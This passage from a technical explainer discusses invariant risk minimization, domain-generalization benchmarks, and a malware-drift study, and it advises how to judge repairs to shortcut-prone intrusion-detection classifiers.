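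The usual version, IRMv1, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. It multiplies the model's output by a factor w, fixed at 1, and measures how quickly the loss in each environment would change if w changed. A high rate means the current classifier is not the best one for that environment.

The idea has two practical limits for security data. If the red team worked from admin hosts on all three networks and the benign data always omitted administrators, the shortcut would be as stable across the networks as a real sign of attack. If the networks have different rates of attack, even a real sign can seem unstable. With a likelihood ratio of 80, suspicious behaviour means a 45% chance of an attack in the invented training data and a 0.16% chance on the live network. Developers would have to equalise the attack rates first, for example by reweighting.

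Invariant risk minimization (IRM) also has mathematical faults. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version can miss the stable relationship even in very simple problems, and then do worse than ordinary training in new environments. They also find it extremely sensitive to which samples are in the data. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a classifier can come very close to the best IRM score while relying heavily on unstable features, and then do worse than guessing in a sufficiently different environment.

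### How much these methods gain over ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight alternatives on seven image datasets. The comparison used 45,900 neural networks, each tested on an environment held out from training. No alternative beat the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than one percentage point.

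Coloured MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits whose colour is a shortcut. The table lists it separately because the results depended on how the researchers chose the training settings.

| Method | All seven datasets, settings chosen on training environments | Coloured MNIST, settings chosen on training environments | Coloured MNIST, settings chosen on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
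| IRM | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 52.0% | 61.2% |

IRM was clearly better on the coloured digits only when the researchers used labelled data from the test environment to choose its settings. A developer with such data from the target network could also train on it.

These results do not contradict those of Sagawa and colleagues, who defined groups by combinations of the label and a known shortcut. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used whole environments instead. Group DRO is more promising when developers already know what the shortcut is. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) still describes ordinary training as hard to beat in new environments, and cites similar results from other benchmarks.

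Some evidence from malware detection is more encouraging. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, trained Android malware detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 to June 2025. They treated each month of training data as an environment and combined a modified IRM with contrastive learning, which teaches a network to place similar apps close together. The table gives Area Under Time for the F1 score of a neural network that uses Drebin's features.

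| Training method | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.859 | 0.726 | 0.689 |
| With contrastive learning | 0.913 | 0.750 | 0.720 |
| With contrastive learning and modified IRM | 0.928 | 0.794 | 0.717 |

Contrastive learning accounts for most of the gain in 2015. Modified IRM added 0.015 that year and 0.044 in 2018, but nothing in 2021. By 2025 the full method scored 0.654, compared with 0.616 for ordinary training. The experiment measures resistance to changes in malware over time, so it is only indirect evidence about a shortcut such as the admin role.

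### When to accept a lower score or no model

A successful repair often lowers the laboratory score. The reweighted model raises the same alerts as the behaviour rule, which did worse than the role rule in the laboratory but better on the live network. Developers who judged the repair by the original test set would reject it.

Removing a shortcut sometimes leaves no useful signal. Suppose the logs in the example did not record whether a program had read stored passwords. Every other feature predicts attacks only through the role, so after reweighting the model would give every logon the same score. No training method could improve on this, because nothing else in the records would separate attacks from normal work. The developers would need another source of data, such as logs of the programs that run on each host.

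A real signal can also be too weak to use. Only 16 of the repaired model's 10,016 alerts are attacks. If analysts checked 500 of these alerts at random, they would find fewer than one attack on average. The model might still help an investigator who already suspected a particular host, but it should not send alerts by itself.

### Which tests to repeat

Any repair can leave part of the old shortcut in place or create a new one, so developers need to repeat the tests that could reveal either problem.

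| What changed | What could go wrong | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The new records are recognisable by their date, source or host | Trace the labels, tabulate them against the new collection's hosts and dates, and retrain the suspect-field baseline |
| Features | Other fields still reveal the role, or a useful signal is gone | Predict the role from the remaining features, and check recall for each type of attack |
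| Training method | The model relies on a few heavily weighted records, or the old threshold no longer works | Score each role separately, swap the role in matched records, and retrain with different random seeds and without one rare host at a time |

After any of these changes, developers should also repeat the silent trial and the group holdout, using new hosts or sites for the holdout. They should not apply the training weights to the test data, because analysts will receive unweighted alerts.
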